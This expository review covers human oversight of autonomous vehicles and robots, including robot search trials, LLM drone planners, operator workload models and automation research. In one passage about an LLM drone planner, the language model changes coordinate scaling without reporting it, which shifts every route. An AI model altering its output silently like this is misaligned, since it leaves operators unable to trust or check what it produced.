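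*(0.4 × 0.5) ÷ (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.02) = 94%*

The program then runs the matching handler, which passes a parked car, passes a lorry with caution, or waits for an animal to leave. If uncertainty remains, the car can wait or edge forward to gather more information. If no handler fits, the program hands control to the driver. A single model covering everything would be impractical, because even 30 intersections and three kinds of obstacle would require 30 × 40³, or 1.92 million, states.

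This experiment did compare results with and without human help. The simulated route had twelve obstacles, three for each of the car's three automated handlers and three that no handler recognised. Without handlers or a driver, the car could not finish, because each obstacle would have caused a collision or an endless wait. With the driver dealing with every obstacle, it finished in 750 seconds after twelve handovers. With the driver and all three handlers, it finished in 600 seconds after three handovers. Each obstacle the car handled itself saved about 17 seconds, most of which was probably handover time.

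The time saved is informative, but the driver's perfect record only reflects the simulation's assumption that the driver could handle anything. The simulation measures how often the car needs a person, but not how much a real person would help.

Svegliato and colleagues also prove that their car is "robust", meaning that it has a reliable handler for every exception on its list. The proof covers only obstacles that the car detects and identifies correctly. If an unfamiliar object looks like a parked car, the autonomous car might assign a high probability to its being one, and would then try to pass it without asking the driver.

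### Planners built on language models

Language models could reduce the need to program every case in advance, because they contain general knowledge that a drone's designers never had to write down. They also let an operator state a goal in plain words. In Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues' *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), the operator might write that some houses need checking because one could be on fire. A language model finds the houses on an old aerial map and marks up to 15 points to inspect. Ordinary software divides the points among up to five drones, and a small vision model flags pictures that seem to show a fire.

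People helped the OPS-USERS planner mainly by judging where to search, and here a language model makes a similar choice. In simulations, one drone took an average of 505 seconds to visit the chosen points, compared with 2,432 seconds to photograph the whole map. Across 255 simulated missions involving house fires, wildfires, road collisions and oil spills, the drones found the incident in 244 (95.7%).

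Five of the 11 failures occurred because the language model had marked no point near the incident. In the other six, a drone flew over the incident but the vision model did not report it. The operator sees the marked points before launch and could in principle have caught the five planning mistakes, but would have received no picture of the incident in the other six cases. Correcting all five mistakes would therefore have raised the success rate only to 97.6%.

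False alarms may create more work for the operator than missed incidents. A typical mission returned 37 pictures, and in a typical house-fire mission about a third of the pictures did not show the fire. A mission counted as successful if at least one picture showed the incident, so the success rate does not measure the work of finding that picture. Sautenkov and colleagues had no human participants, but they plan to study whether operators catch such errors. Their simulation had no wind, battery limits or obstacles, and nothing went wrong during a flight, so it tested planning much more than recovery.

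In an early version, the language model also wrote the code that sent the drones out. One model changed the scale of the coordinates without reporting it, which shifted every route, so the designers gave that job to fixed software. They also discard answers with several points evenly spaced along a line, because they treat such points as invented.

*PEACE* (Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella, 2026) also keeps the language model from controlling the drone directly. The model reads the operator's request and a description of the scene, then writes a complete list of commands. Other software carries them out in order and goes back to the model only if a command fails. A separate check keeps the drone within a permitted height range and area, whatever commands the model writes.

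Uysal and colleagues tried 108 written instructions in simulation. They describe three recurring kinds of failure but give no success rates. Some plans broke the required format or the mission's rules. In other cases, the drone could not identify an object with confidence, and long periods of uncertainty made its search plans useless. The safety check also rejected some commands, as intended, which could end the mission.

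Uysal and colleagues call their design brittle when the scene changes during a mission. Suppose the operator asks the drone to fly to a person beside a car, and the person walks away after the model has made its plan. The drone flies to the empty spot, and because every command has worked, the system doesn't replan. A new plan would use an updated description of the scene, but the system makes one only when a command fails. In a mission with several steps, an undetected failure in one can also ruin the steps that follow.

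### Which disruptions still need a person

These studies measured success on disruptions that the designers had anticipated. The air-ground replanner had a clock to compare with its schedule, and the robots with broken equipment had a complete list of working skills. A high score on such tests is good evidence that the software can handle that kind of disruption, but weak evidence that it can handle others. In a stricter test, a separate team would choose the disruptions and keep them secret from the designers.

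Automated replanning is a better choice than human intervention when the system's sensors can measure the problem, the goals have not changed and the remaining vehicles can still do the work. Short delays, moderate headwinds and the confirmed loss of one drone often meet these conditions. In such cases, an operator is slower than the software and may disrupt a plan the software was about to repair.

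When a mission can no longer be completed as planned, people still have to decide whether to accept a late result, send more equipment or give up part of the task, unless someone has ranked its parts in advance. They also have to notice when a plan that seems to be working has the wrong goal or relies on a faulty sensor. If the residents of a flooded street have moved to a school, a drone can photograph every house on time without triggering a replanner. If a battery gauge reads too high, the replanner can complete every check correctly and still leave the drone stranded.

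The division of work changes as designers add handlers for problems that people used to solve. In the driving simulation, each new handler removed three of the driver's handovers, but the driver still had to deal with unrecognised obstacles. Records of how often operators helped before such a change will therefore overstate how often they need to help afterwards, although the remaining cases may be harder.

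## Trials with robot teams in search-and-rescue courses

Physical robots face problems that a simulation may leave out, such as wet rock, loose fencing and radio links that drop out. In a field trial similar in design to the OPS-USERS comparison, robot teams found 90 of 96 hidden objects with an expert operator guiding them and 79 without guidance, though most of that difference came from one bad run.

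### The DARPA Subterranean Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the Subterranean Challenge to speed up the development of robots that can search tunnels, underground buildings and caves after a disaster. The final took place in a Kentucky cavern in September 2021. Each team had an hour to find 40 objects, including backpacks, ropes, mobile phones and mannequins that stood in for survivors. A team scored a point for each object it identified correctly and located to within 5 metres. Each team could submit only 45 reports, which discouraged guessing.

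Only one person per team, the human supervisor, could command the robots or see their data during the run. Biggie, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments*, explain that the robots had to manage mostly by themselves because GPS does not work underground and radio contact comes and goes, even when robots drop relay beacons along their route. The supervisor could help only the robots that were in contact, so the others had to keep exploring and report back later.

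### Robot teams with and without an operator

*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) covers 16 missions using the robots of Team CSIRO Data61, which tied for the top score in the final and came second on a tie-break. Four of the missions were hour-long runs in natural caves in Queensland, each with an operator. In those four hours, the operators drove robots by hand for less than nine minutes in total. Because the operators had done so little, the researchers designed the other 12 missions to test whether the robots could manage alone.

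The trials used three courses built at a test site in Brisbane, each with ramps, rocks, stairs, dark areas, dead ends and 16 hidden objects. Each 30-minute mission used three or four ground robots, a mix of tracked vehicles and Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robots. The two operators each had experience of about 100 runs. On each course, each operator first ran a mission in which he could intervene freely, then one in which he had to leave the robots alone.

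The operators still confirmed the robots' finds in the second kind of mission because the detection software gave many false alarms, so both sides of the comparison included routine approval, as in OPS-USERS. But operators could correct an object's type or position only in the guided missions, and one operator credited a point in the first mission to such a correction. The difference in scores therefore includes the value of both those corrections and redirecting robots.

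| Missions | Course | Objects found with guidance (of 16) | Objects found without guidance (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 16 | 13 |
| 5 and 6 | 2 | 14 | 7 |
| 7 and 8 | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| 9 and 10 | 3 | 15 | 14 |
| 11 and 12 | 3 | 16 | 16 |
| Total | | 90 | 79 |

Robinson and colleagues give the unguided total as 81, which appears to include two objects that the operator confirmed just after time ran out in Mission 8. Excluding those two, guidance added 11 objects in six missions, or 1.8 per mission. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one object fewer to nearly five more per mission, so the scores alone are consistent with guidance having made no difference. The guided teams also covered 11% more ground.

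Seven of the 11 extra objects came from Missions 5 and 6. On the second course, the researchers had added an obstacle that left only a narrow gap. In Mission 5, an operator steered the robots through the difficult area. In Mission 6, the operator was not allowed to help. One robot got through a tight spot but then stopped because the software gave it no new task on the other side, and the team went nearly 13 minutes without finding anything. The operator thought that driving the robot a little farther or setting a couple of waypoints would have been enough.

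Yet in Mission 8, on the same course without guidance, the robots found as many objects as the guided team. The narrow gap evidently stopped the robots on some runs but not others. An operator on this system may therefore add little to most missions and a great deal to a few, so an average over six pairs depends heavily on how many bad runs they include.

The guided teams detected their first object sooner, after 2 minutes 24 seconds on average, compared with 3 minutes 2 seconds without guidance. But their operators took 35 seconds longer to look at each report and another 70 seconds longer to submit it. A delay of that length could matter if the object is an injured person. The order of the missions probably exaggerates the difference, because by the second mission the operator had already seen the same objects in the same places.

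Observers with emergency stops followed the robots in both conditions, ready to prevent damage. Robinson and colleagues counted two safety events with guidance and three without, which they describe as a 34% lower rate per minute of robot time. A difference of one event is too small to show that operators made the robots safer.

### Why the operators stepped in

In the guided missions, the robots spent about 70% of the time on tasks the operator had set or in areas the operator had prioritized, while choosing their own paths. The operators drove a robot directly for only about two minutes per mission.

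In interviews, the operators often said they had stepped in to save time. Left alone, a robot might examine every nearby corner before moving on to a large unexplored branch. The software also needed time to plan and limited the robot's speed, so a person with a good radio link could get it somewhere faster. Operators also intervened to get robots through narrow doors or away from obstacles, and to keep them out of an area of boulders where a Spot was likely to fall. They also knew which robot suited which place. One preferred to send Spots into the tunnel because they handled its many side branches better.

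Some interventions had weaker reasons, and at least some of these were not motivated interventions. One operator said that he had wanted to intervene more because he was in a bad mood after trouble with the robots. Another gave "panic" as a reason for switching to manual control when he knew there were objects left to find. After the first mission, an operator doubted that the hints he had given the robots were necessary.

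Human intervention could also cause damage. In an earlier cave run outside the experiment, operators who doubted the software took manual control, and the robots rolled over and broke some of their hardware. Operators could also miss things. In Mission 5, the operator did not notice an entire branch of the course until near the end, and thought the two objects he had not found might be there.

Watching the unguided missions made both operators trust the software more, and they expected to intervene less in future. After Mission 12, one said the robots seemed to have covered the course faster than he had, and they had found all 16 objects nearly four minutes sooner. Unlike the computer-game players on OPS-USERS, these experts seem to have trusted the software too little. One suggested that new operators should start by watching the robots work alone.

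### Five interventions in one hour

The University of Colorado's Team MARBLE came third in the Challenge final with 18 of the 40 points. Its two wheeled robots and two Spots explored by themselves for most of the hour. Apart from launching them, the supervisor took manual control five times, and Biggie and colleagues recorded each occasion:

| Start (minutes into the run) | Reason | Duration | Result | Points that followed |
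|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3:02 | Take a Spot into a narrow cave corridor | 240 seconds | Succeeded | 2 |
| 21:54 | Take a Spot through a foggy tunnel | 598 seconds | Succeeded | 6 |
| 35:04 | Keep a wheeled robot from leaving the course | 24 seconds | Succeeded | 0 |
| 39:24 | Take a Spot down a flight of stairs | 200 seconds | Failed | 0 |
| 49:40 | Keep a wheeled robot from leaving the course | 21 seconds | Succeeded | 0 |

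(The points follow the paper's description of the run. Its own log gives six points to the corridor and two to the fog, apparently by mistake.)

The interventions lasted 217 seconds on average and took up 18 minutes of the hour in total. The two that led to points made up for known limits of the software. For safety, the designers had set cautious limits on the spaces that the planner would enter, which ruled out some narrow passages. The planner also could not find a route through dense fog, but the supervisor could see enough on a low-resolution video feed to steer the robot through. The robot then went back to exploring by itself and found six more objects.

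The original design did not include the video feed. The team added it by changing the settings of its communication network, and it let the supervisor deal with fog that the software could not handle. Operators can sometimes help with an unforeseen problem only if they have information that nobody expected them to need.

The attempt on the stairs failed because the link to the robot kept dropping. Driving by hand needs a continuous connection, whereas a waypoint has to arrive only once. But a waypoint might not have helped, since downward stairs were one of the obstacles that had stopped the robots when they explored alone. The two interventions near the exit were precautions and may have been unnecessary, because the planner already treated the area outside as explored. They took only 45 seconds in total.

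Eight of the team's 18 points followed interventions, but the supervisor may have added fewer than eight, because without the detours the robots would have searched elsewhere and might have found other objects. Taking control also used up the supervisor's attention. The supervisor missed three objects because of the workload, although they were in data that reached the base station; the detection software had failed to report them. But the supervisor scored five objects by spotting them in video that the software had misjudged, and two more by correcting reported positions. Some of these seven may be among the eight that followed interventions, so the figures can't be added together.

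Two robots also broke down before the end. One wheeled robot had a hardware failure after about 37 minutes, and three minutes later a Spot slipped on a rock and fell. The supervisor could not restart the first or stand the second back up. For platform failures like these, the team suggests better protection from vibration and software that lets a fallen Spot right itself.

### How experience changes interventions

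Both operators in the Brisbane trial were experts. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of people in a simulator that uses CSIRO's navigation software and maps based on its Challenge missions. Of the 27 participants, 11 were novices, 11 knew some robotics but were new to the simulator, and five were experienced.

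Each participant watched a tracked robot explore four tunnel systems. The robot eventually got stuck in three of them and turned away from an unexplored tunnel in the other. The participant could intervene once per system, by placing a waypoint. The robot's movements up to then were prerecorded, so everyone saw the same problem develop. The researchers then ran the simulation forward to measure how much ground the robot covered after each intervention, and compared this with the ground it covered without one.

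Novices stepped in earliest, often before the robot failed. They reacted to obvious signs, such as a robot standing still near a wall. Experienced participants waited longer because they knew the robot might free itself. They also tended to point it away from the trouble, while less experienced participants often sent it on a detour. In one system, they directed it into the narrow tunnel that was causing the difficulty.

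Jiang and colleagues report the size of these differences as partial eta squared:

*partial eta squared = variation due to one factor ÷ (variation due to that factor + unexplained variation)*

| Measure | Effect of expertise | Effect of the tunnel system |
|---|---|---|
| Time of intervention | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Position of waypoint | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| Area covered afterwards | 0.09 | 0.55 |

(For area covered, the expertise comparison includes the robot working alone as a fourth group.)

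All three measures depended much more on the problem the robot faced than on who was watching it, but the experienced and intermediate groups still covered significantly more ground than the robot did alone. The novices didn't cover significantly more, and some of their interventions reduced the area covered.

In the third system, the robot alone did better than the people who intervened. It worked well until near the end, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a shorter new one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this mistake. Those who intervened earlier changed a plan that was still working, and the experiment's rules did not let them intervene again. The result may therefore overstate the harm a hasty operator would do if allowed to intervene more than once.

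Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their skill. On a scale of 1 to 10, novices rated their confidence at 7.0 on average and experienced participants at 6.8, compared with 4.2 for the intermediate group, though only 19 people gave usable ratings. Most participants, especially novices, preferred the robot to ask for help. That would work for a robot that can detect that it is stuck, but in the third system the robot was moving normally and there was nothing obvious to trigger a request.

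These results are less certain than the statistics suggest. The analysis appears to treat the 108 interventions as independent, although each person made four of them, and the experienced group had only five members. The finding about novices still matters for the Brisbane trial, where two experts achieved the gain of 1.8 objects per mission. If beginners often fail to improve on the software, a newly trained operator may add much less.

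### How terrain changes the need for help

Researchers were counting interventions on real terrain long before the Subterranean Challenge. At NIST, the US standards institute, Scholtz, Antonishek and Young studied semi-autonomous off-road driving in *Evaluation of Operator Interventions in Autonomous Off-Road Driving* (2003). Their *Operator Interventions in Autonomous Off-Road Driving* (2004) compares the number and type of interventions in arid and wooded terrain. It also measures how long operators needed to gain situation awareness, meaning an understanding of where the vehicle was and what surrounded it. Operators who have been busy with something else need this time before choosing a correction, so terrain that is harder to interpret can make interventions slower as well as more frequent. Scholtz used such measurements in *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining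 the Ratio of Operators* (2004) and concluded that one person could feasibly control two of these vehicles in either terrain.

In *An Evaluation of Operator Workload, During Partially-Autonomous Vehicle Operations*, Schipani describes US Army trials of a 3,500-pound driverless vehicle that produced detailed counts of operator interventions. Operators could intervene only under about 15 defined conditions, such as when the vehicle requested help after backing up at least three times without finding a way past an obstacle. Because these rules left less to the operators' moods or habits than in Brisbane, the counts are a better measure of when the vehicle was in trouble.

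| Terrain | Interventions on the easier course | Interventions on the harder course | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arid | 3 | 45 | 171 of 177 |
| Wooded | 110 | 67 | 155 of 181 |
| Urban | 48 | 58 | 264 of 288 |

Operators intervened about once every four missions in arid terrain and about once per mission in the woods. The source of the trouble changed too. The harder arid course had ravines, the wooded one had dense trees and narrow bridges, and the urban one had rubble and abandoned cars. (The urban routes were shorter, so their counts per mission are not directly comparable with the others.)

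In the woods, the vehicle needed more help on the course that military experts had rated as easier. Schipani blames bad weather, which had changed the ground. If the Army had assigned operators according to those ratings, it would have put more of them on the course that needed less help. The trials also had no automation-only baseline, so we can't tell how much the help improved the results.

### Designing a better comparison

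Field trials can reveal problems that nobody thought to put in a simulator. In Brisbane, one robot pulled on temporary fencing, another fell into a ditch, and one Spot walked onto another that the team had left on the course. Each of these could now become a simulator scenario. Field trials also test all the equipment that an intervention depends on, including the radio link that failed on the stairs.

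The same accidents make it hard to measure an operator's contribution, because no two runs are alike. If scores in other missions varied as much as in Brisbane, researchers would need about 30 pairs of missions to estimate the average gain to within one object. At the Brisbane rate of 12 missions in three days, that would take about 15 days of testing, which is expensive but possible.

Researchers could reduce the biases in the design by alternating the order of guided and unguided runs, having someone who had not seen the course confirm the finds, and including less experienced operators. More missions alone would not correct these biases. In Brisbane, the researchers placed the radio relays before each mission, so the operators had a better connection than a rescue team would have in an unfamiliar mine. One operator said he paid little attention to the robots' safety because observers were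 watching them. Without the relays and observers, operators would probably be able to contact fewer robots and have more to worry about, but the robots would also be at greater risk when left alone. The trial therefore cannot show whether an operator would help more or less in a real rescue.

Simulators could help with the shortage of missions. Jiang and colleagues showed 27 people the same recorded failure, which no one could do with physical robots. A recording of Mission 6 would let researchers do the same with a failure that actually happened. They could measure how many operators notice that a robot has stopped beyond a narrow gap, how long they take, and how many get it moving again.

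## Limits on the operator: workload, queues and lost readiness

An operator who knows how to free a stalled robot may still leave it stuck because another robot needs attention first, because they don't notice the problem, or because long stretches of watching have left them out of practice. Better automation reduces the competing demands on operators, but it can make them more likely to miss problems and give them less practice at fixing them.

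### How many vehicles one person can serve

Engineers estimate an operator's capacity with a quantity called fan-out, which depends on two times. Neglect time is how long a vehicle performs acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to bring it back up to standard. While one vehicle runs by itself, the operator can serve as many others as there are interaction times in one neglect time. Counting the first vehicle as well gives:

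*fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1*

Suppose a drone works alone for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help. The operator can help five others in those 10 minutes, so the fan-out is six. Helping six drones for 2 minutes each fills the whole 12-minute cycle, so the operator has no spare time. This works only if the drones need help one at a time.

Real requests bunch together, and Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, therefore add waiting. A vehicle in trouble may wait while the operator works on its problem, while the operator finishes with another vehicle, or while the operator has not yet realised that it needs help. Interaction time already includes the first of these waits, so only the other two lower the result:

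*fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + time in the queue + time unnoticed) + 1*

If each drone in the example waits a minute in the queue and goes unnoticed for another minute, the fan-out falls to 10 ÷ 4 + 1 = 3.5, so the operator can look after three drones instead of six.

The revised formula is only a rough guide. A drone in the queue doesn't take up the operator's time, since the operator is busy with another drone, so the lower figure is better understood as the number of drones that receive acceptable service. Waiting time also grows with each drone added, so a planner can't measure it with three drones and assume it will be the same with ten.

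Mitchell and colleagues tested these ideas on operators who each managed four simulated combat drones with a schedule of targets. The drones waited mostly because operators did not realise that a drone needed attention. The researchers concluded that this delay puts a clear upper limit on how many vehicles one person can manage, because faster software does little to shorten it.

The most automated of the four versions of the decision software acted unless the operator objected. It did best on several measures, but its drones destroyed friendly targets by mistake more often. Operators performed worst with a version that predicted busy periods and suggested ways to relieve them. Its display led operators to try to perfect the whole schedule for all four drones when they only needed to fix the next few minutes, and the extra work overwhelmed them.

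*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* compares earlier simulations with different amounts of automation. One person could manage one drone when navigating it and running its mission by hand, and four or five when software helped with navigation and proposed actions for approval. Operators managed eight to twelve only when software navigated by itself or acted unless the operator objected. These numbers are not firm limits, because most of the studies relied on experts to judge whether performance was acceptable, and the paper assigned the levels of automation afterwards.

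*GURU (2026)*, a paper on automating engineering and operations, cites field studies in which one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds, but the person's measured workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold.

### Why performance falls above 70% utilisation

Utilisation is the share of mission time an operator spends on tasks other than monitoring. Mitchell and colleagues cite researchers who, in the 1970s and 1980s, advised keeping it below 70% because of people's mental and physical limits.

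In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) tested the rule on 42 US Navy personnel, who redirected simulated missiles in flight. Participants coped with 8 or 12 missiles, but with 16, their situational awareness and their performance on three measures dropped significantly. The results supported 70% as a threshold for predicting the decline.

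Part of the decline would occur even if people worked equally well at any workload. When requests arrive at random and vary in length, a standard result for a queue with one server gives:

*average wait = average handling time × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)*

With 2-minute requests, the average wait is 2 minutes at 50% utilisation, 4.7 minutes at 70% and 18 minutes at 90%. Above 70%, each extra vehicle adds much more waiting than the one before, although the wait does not jump suddenly at that point. In the drone example, keeping utilisation below 70% would reduce the fan-out from six to four, even before allowing for unnoticed problems.

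Average workload over a whole mission can hide a short period of overload. An operator who is busy for 40% of an hour may be idle for most of it and overloaded for the ten minutes after a storm arrives. The collaborating operators on OPS-USERS, who were busy 44% of the time on average, never had to deal with several failures at once.

### What happens when everyone asks at once

A large fleet can share a pool of operators, so a vehicle waits only if all of them are busy. In an invented example, 500 vehicles each need help once an hour, for one minute. That makes 500 minutes of work per hour, enough to keep 8.3 operators busy.

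Nine operators could do the work, but they would be busy 93% of the time. If requests arrive at random and vary in length, about three-quarters of the vehicles would have to wait, and the average wait across all requests would be 68 seconds. Twelve operators would be enough for an ordinary hour, because they would be busy 69% of the time, fewer than one vehicle in five would have to wait, and the average wait would be 3 seconds.

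If a problem affects the whole city and each vehicle sends six requests for help an hour, the fleet sends 50 requests a minute. It then needs 50 operators to keep pace, or 72 to keep utilisation below 70%. The 12 on duty can answer only 12 requests a minute, so the backlog initially grows by 38 a minute.

If vehicles make no further requests while waiting for help, the backlog would level off at about 380 vehicles, because the other 120 would generate requests only as fast as the 12 operators could handle them. Each vehicle would then wait about half an hour for one minute of help. If the request rate returned to normal at that point, clearing the queue would still take nearly an hour, because the operators would also have to answer new requests.

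A company that set its staffing from average demand would not see this risk in its ordinary records. The calculation for the normal hour is valid only if vehicles get into trouble independently. It is wrong when their problems have a common cause, as when a blackout in San Francisco produced a surge of requests from driverless taxis. Training the 12 operators to work twice as fast would raise their capacity to 24 requests a minute, still less than half of what the fleet needs.

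One remedy is to reduce the operator's workload when demand surges. Mitchell and colleagues describe an experiment by Wilson and Russell in which software slowed a simulated combat drone when physiological signals suggested that its operator was overloaded. Operators hit more targets and missed fewer chances to release weapons. Slowing the vehicle works only if the mission can be delayed, and a slow vehicle in traffic may create a new problem.

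### The Wing study of delivery-drone supervisors

Supervising more vehicles doesn't always add work. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) studied six pilots at Wing, a delivery company whose drones take orders, fly and return without individual instructions. Each pilot supervised two one-hour simulations of deliveries around Dallas and Fort Worth. An average of about 30 drones were in flight in the first session and 76 in the second.

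Each session had six 10-minute parts. Normal flying alternated with an approaching crewed aircraft, then two approaching aircraft, and finally bad weather. The pilots had to decide whether to pause the whole delivery system, and the researchers intended only the weather to make them do so. Sensors recorded heart rate, eye movements, muscle activity and speech, and an algorithm used these to estimate workload from 0 to 100, where 60 or more meant overload.

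| Measure | First session, 10 launch sites (3 pilots) | First session, 24 launch sites (3 pilots) | Second session, 24 launch sites (6 pilots) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average drones in flight | 27 | 31 | 76 |
| Workload predicted by a computer model | 78 | 78 | 92 |
| Workload estimated from sensors | 28.5 | 29.4 | 29.2 |
| Workload as rated by the pilots | 24.0 | 20.8 | 18.4 |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 92.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% |

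The computer model predicted overload in every condition, although its designers had already assumed that workload grows slowly with the number of drones:

*workload = workload with one drone × (1 + 0.5 × natural logarithm of the number of drones)*

By this formula, going from 30 to 76 drones adds only 17% to the workload. The sensors detected no increase during normal flying. An approaching aircraft raised workload slightly, by about the same amount in the small and large fleets. With two aircraft, having more drones added very slightly to the workload towards the end.

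These results show that the number of drones matters little when the drones solve their own problems and the pilot's main decision, to pause, applies to all of them at once. The study doesn't test a fleet in which each drone needs its own repair, so Adams and colleagues go too far when they say the results "debunk" the theory that more drones harm a pilot's performance. If ten Wing drones had developed different faults, the pilots would have faced the kind of queue that fan-out describes.

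The order of the sessions also favoured the larger fleet. Every pilot supervised it second, after an hour of practice, and several said they found the start of the first session harder because they didn't know what to expect. Practice could therefore have hidden a small increase in workload. With six pilots, finding no measurable difference is weak evidence that workload was the same.

### The change in the weather that pilots missed

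Awareness scores were high, but some pilots failed in the one event that called for action. A little over two minutes into the weather part, a line of coded text changed to report strong winds or low cloud. Later questions showed whether the pilot had noticed and paused deliveries. In the first session, four of the six pilots gave the wrong answer more than two minutes after the change, and three of them were still wrong more than five minutes after it. In the second session, one pilot again answered the later question incorrectly.

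Most of the other questions came when nothing required a pause, so a pilot who expected no change was usually right. The group could therefore score above 92% overall even though half its members missed dangerous weather for five minutes.

In the first session, the pilots directed only 2–3% of their glances at the weather display, compared with about 45% at the display of nearby aircraft. Overload does not explain the delay, since workload during the weather part was about half the overload threshold. Adams and colleagues attribute some of the errors to the briefings before the session, which at first didn't tell pilots when to expect a weather update. Performance improved in the second session, probably because the pilots had learned to check the weather display.

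The display may also have exaggerated the problem. Wing's usual weather tools show live conditions, which an experimenter can't change, so the researchers replaced them with text on a slide. The finding is still useful to designers because it shows that competent, unhurried people can miss a change that makes no sound and does not move.

A second phase was to vary the area's size and geography and the density of drones. Later work has so far dealt mainly with the first phase and related tasks. Adams presented the first phase at a NASA meeting in July 2025, according to Aptima's *m:N Working Group Meeting Summary* (2025). In *Workload Modeling for 1:N UAS Delivery Operations*, Mallampati, Bhagat Smith and colleagues (2025) studied how to predict a supervisor's workload.

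The same group's wildfire simulation shows that an operator's performance depends on more than the number of aircraft. In Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response*, certified pilots each supervised four large firefighting drones while following spoken orders from an air coordinator, repeating them by radio and keeping the drones away from other aircraft. They managed the drones successfully even in complex situations, but performed worse when other aircraft came near, especially when two arrived at the same time from distant places.

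Four aircraft could thus be harder to supervise than 76. At the NASA meeting, Adams said that workload and performance depended more on the need to communicate than on the number of drones. In DroneLife's *NASA Working Group Targets Autonomous Multi-Aircraft UAS Operations* (2026), the Aptima scientist Samantha Emerson says that the density of other traffic, the size of the area and the operator's role also matter. A regulator who capped only the number of drones per pilot might therefore forbid a safe delivery service and allow an overloaded firefighting crew.

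### Alerts and the urge to intervene

An alert can help an operator notice a line of text they would otherwise miss, but it also affects what they decide to do. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) asked 24 people to watch videos from three, five, seven or nine driverless cars at a time and call for help when a car was stuck. Each video had a timer showing how long the car had been stationary and a message giving the reason. After 10 seconds, the border of the video usually turned amber.

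In the last event of each 15-minute trial, the researchers withheld the amber alert border from one car. Participants called for help more often without the alert, both when the car needed it (p = 0.004) and when it did not (p = 0.002). The researchers had expected them to miss more cars that needed help.

The alert therefore reduced both needless and useful interventions. This suggests that it made people less willing to act but no better at telling a stuck car from a waiting one. Bogg and Birrell think it reassured people that the car was aware of its situation. Such an alert is worth having if most stops are harmless and calling for help ties up scarce staff, but it is dangerous if a single stuck car that people miss could block an ambulance.

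The longer a car stood still, the more likely people were to intervene (r = 0.83). More than half of all needless interventions occurred while passengers were getting in or out, which took 45 seconds on average and during which the observer had no information about their progress. Participants suggested a camera inside the car or further messages. Either would provide that information, whereas the amber border only affected how worried people felt.

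The experiment can't fully separate the effect of the alert from surprise at its absence. By the last event, participants had learned to expect an amber border, so they could have mistaken its absence for a fault. Each participant also saw only two stuck cars and two waiting cars without the border.

People relied heavily on the cars' reports. They called for help 92% of the time when a car requested it, and left the car alone 94% of the time when it did not. This is efficient if the car reliably detects its own problems. If it misses one, its all-clear message will keep away the person who might have noticed. Bogg and Birrell recommend that cars send a message when all is well and nothing when they are uncertain. That would make operators more suspicious at the right moments, provided they can tell an uncertain car from one whose radio has failed.

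### Bainbridge's argument about lost practice

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* explains why an operator who notices a problem in time may still handle it badly. Designers often regard people as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks that the designers did not know how to automate, which tend to be the hardest, and must also check that the automation works.

Manual skill also fades without practice. A skilled operator makes a few well-judged adjustments, but one who has not controlled the process for months may overcorrect, wait to see what happens and correct again. Yet operators have to take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

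Operators who control a process by hand know what it is currently doing. Those who take over suddenly have to work this out first, and when an alarm calls them in, they have no time to do so beforehand. Bainbridge notes that staff in process plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the state of the plant.

Checking the automation is a poor substitute for using it. Bainbridge cites vigilance research that found even highly motivated people cannot monitor effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. In the Wing study, the weather changed 52 minutes into the session.

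She also warns that the first operators of an automated system can make it look safer than it is, because they learned their skills under manual control and their successors will not have. A company could reduce operators' practice for years before the effects appeared in its accident record.

How strongly the argument applies depends on what the operator has to do in an emergency. It applies strongly to steering a damaged drone by hand, which takes a great deal of skill that can fade. It applies less to pressing a pause button, where only deciding when to press it takes such skill. If software or a second crew can hold a vehicle in a safe state, the operator has time to rebuild the mental picture of the system that Bainbridge describes.

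### Failures after high automation

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) tested part of this argument in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, a meta-analysis that combined the results of 18 experiments. More automation clearly improved routine performance and, less consistently, reduced workload. But when the automation failed, people who had worked with more of it tended to perform worse, and they understood the situation less well.

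The harm was most likely when the automation went from helping people interpret information, such as by marking a storm's probable path, to choosing what to do, such as by recommending a route. This fits the flight-planning experiments of Layton and colleagues, where pilots who received a complete route looked less closely at the forecast.

The meta-analysis summarises the direction and statistical significance of the effects. It is evidence of a trade-off, but designers can't use it to estimate how many extra seconds or errors to expect. Eighteen experiments are also a small sample for such different tasks, and participants in laboratory studies often have only an hour or two of training.

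In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the same trade-off among licensed nuclear operators in a realistic control-room simulator and did not find it. Experienced crews may have ways of staying informed that students in a laboratory lack. Designers should therefore test for this risk in each system rather than assume it will appear everywhere.

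### How long drivers take to resume control

Automated driving provides many more measurements of how quickly people can take over. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of cars that could at least steer and control their speed at the same time. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to resume control after a warning or the event that required them to act.

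That average is a poor basis for a safety margin, because a designer who allowed 3 seconds would leave a large minority of drivers without enough time. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device such as a phone or doing another task that required them to look away. The times also varied more between drivers in situations where the average was longer, so the slowest drivers fall furthest behind the average in those situations.

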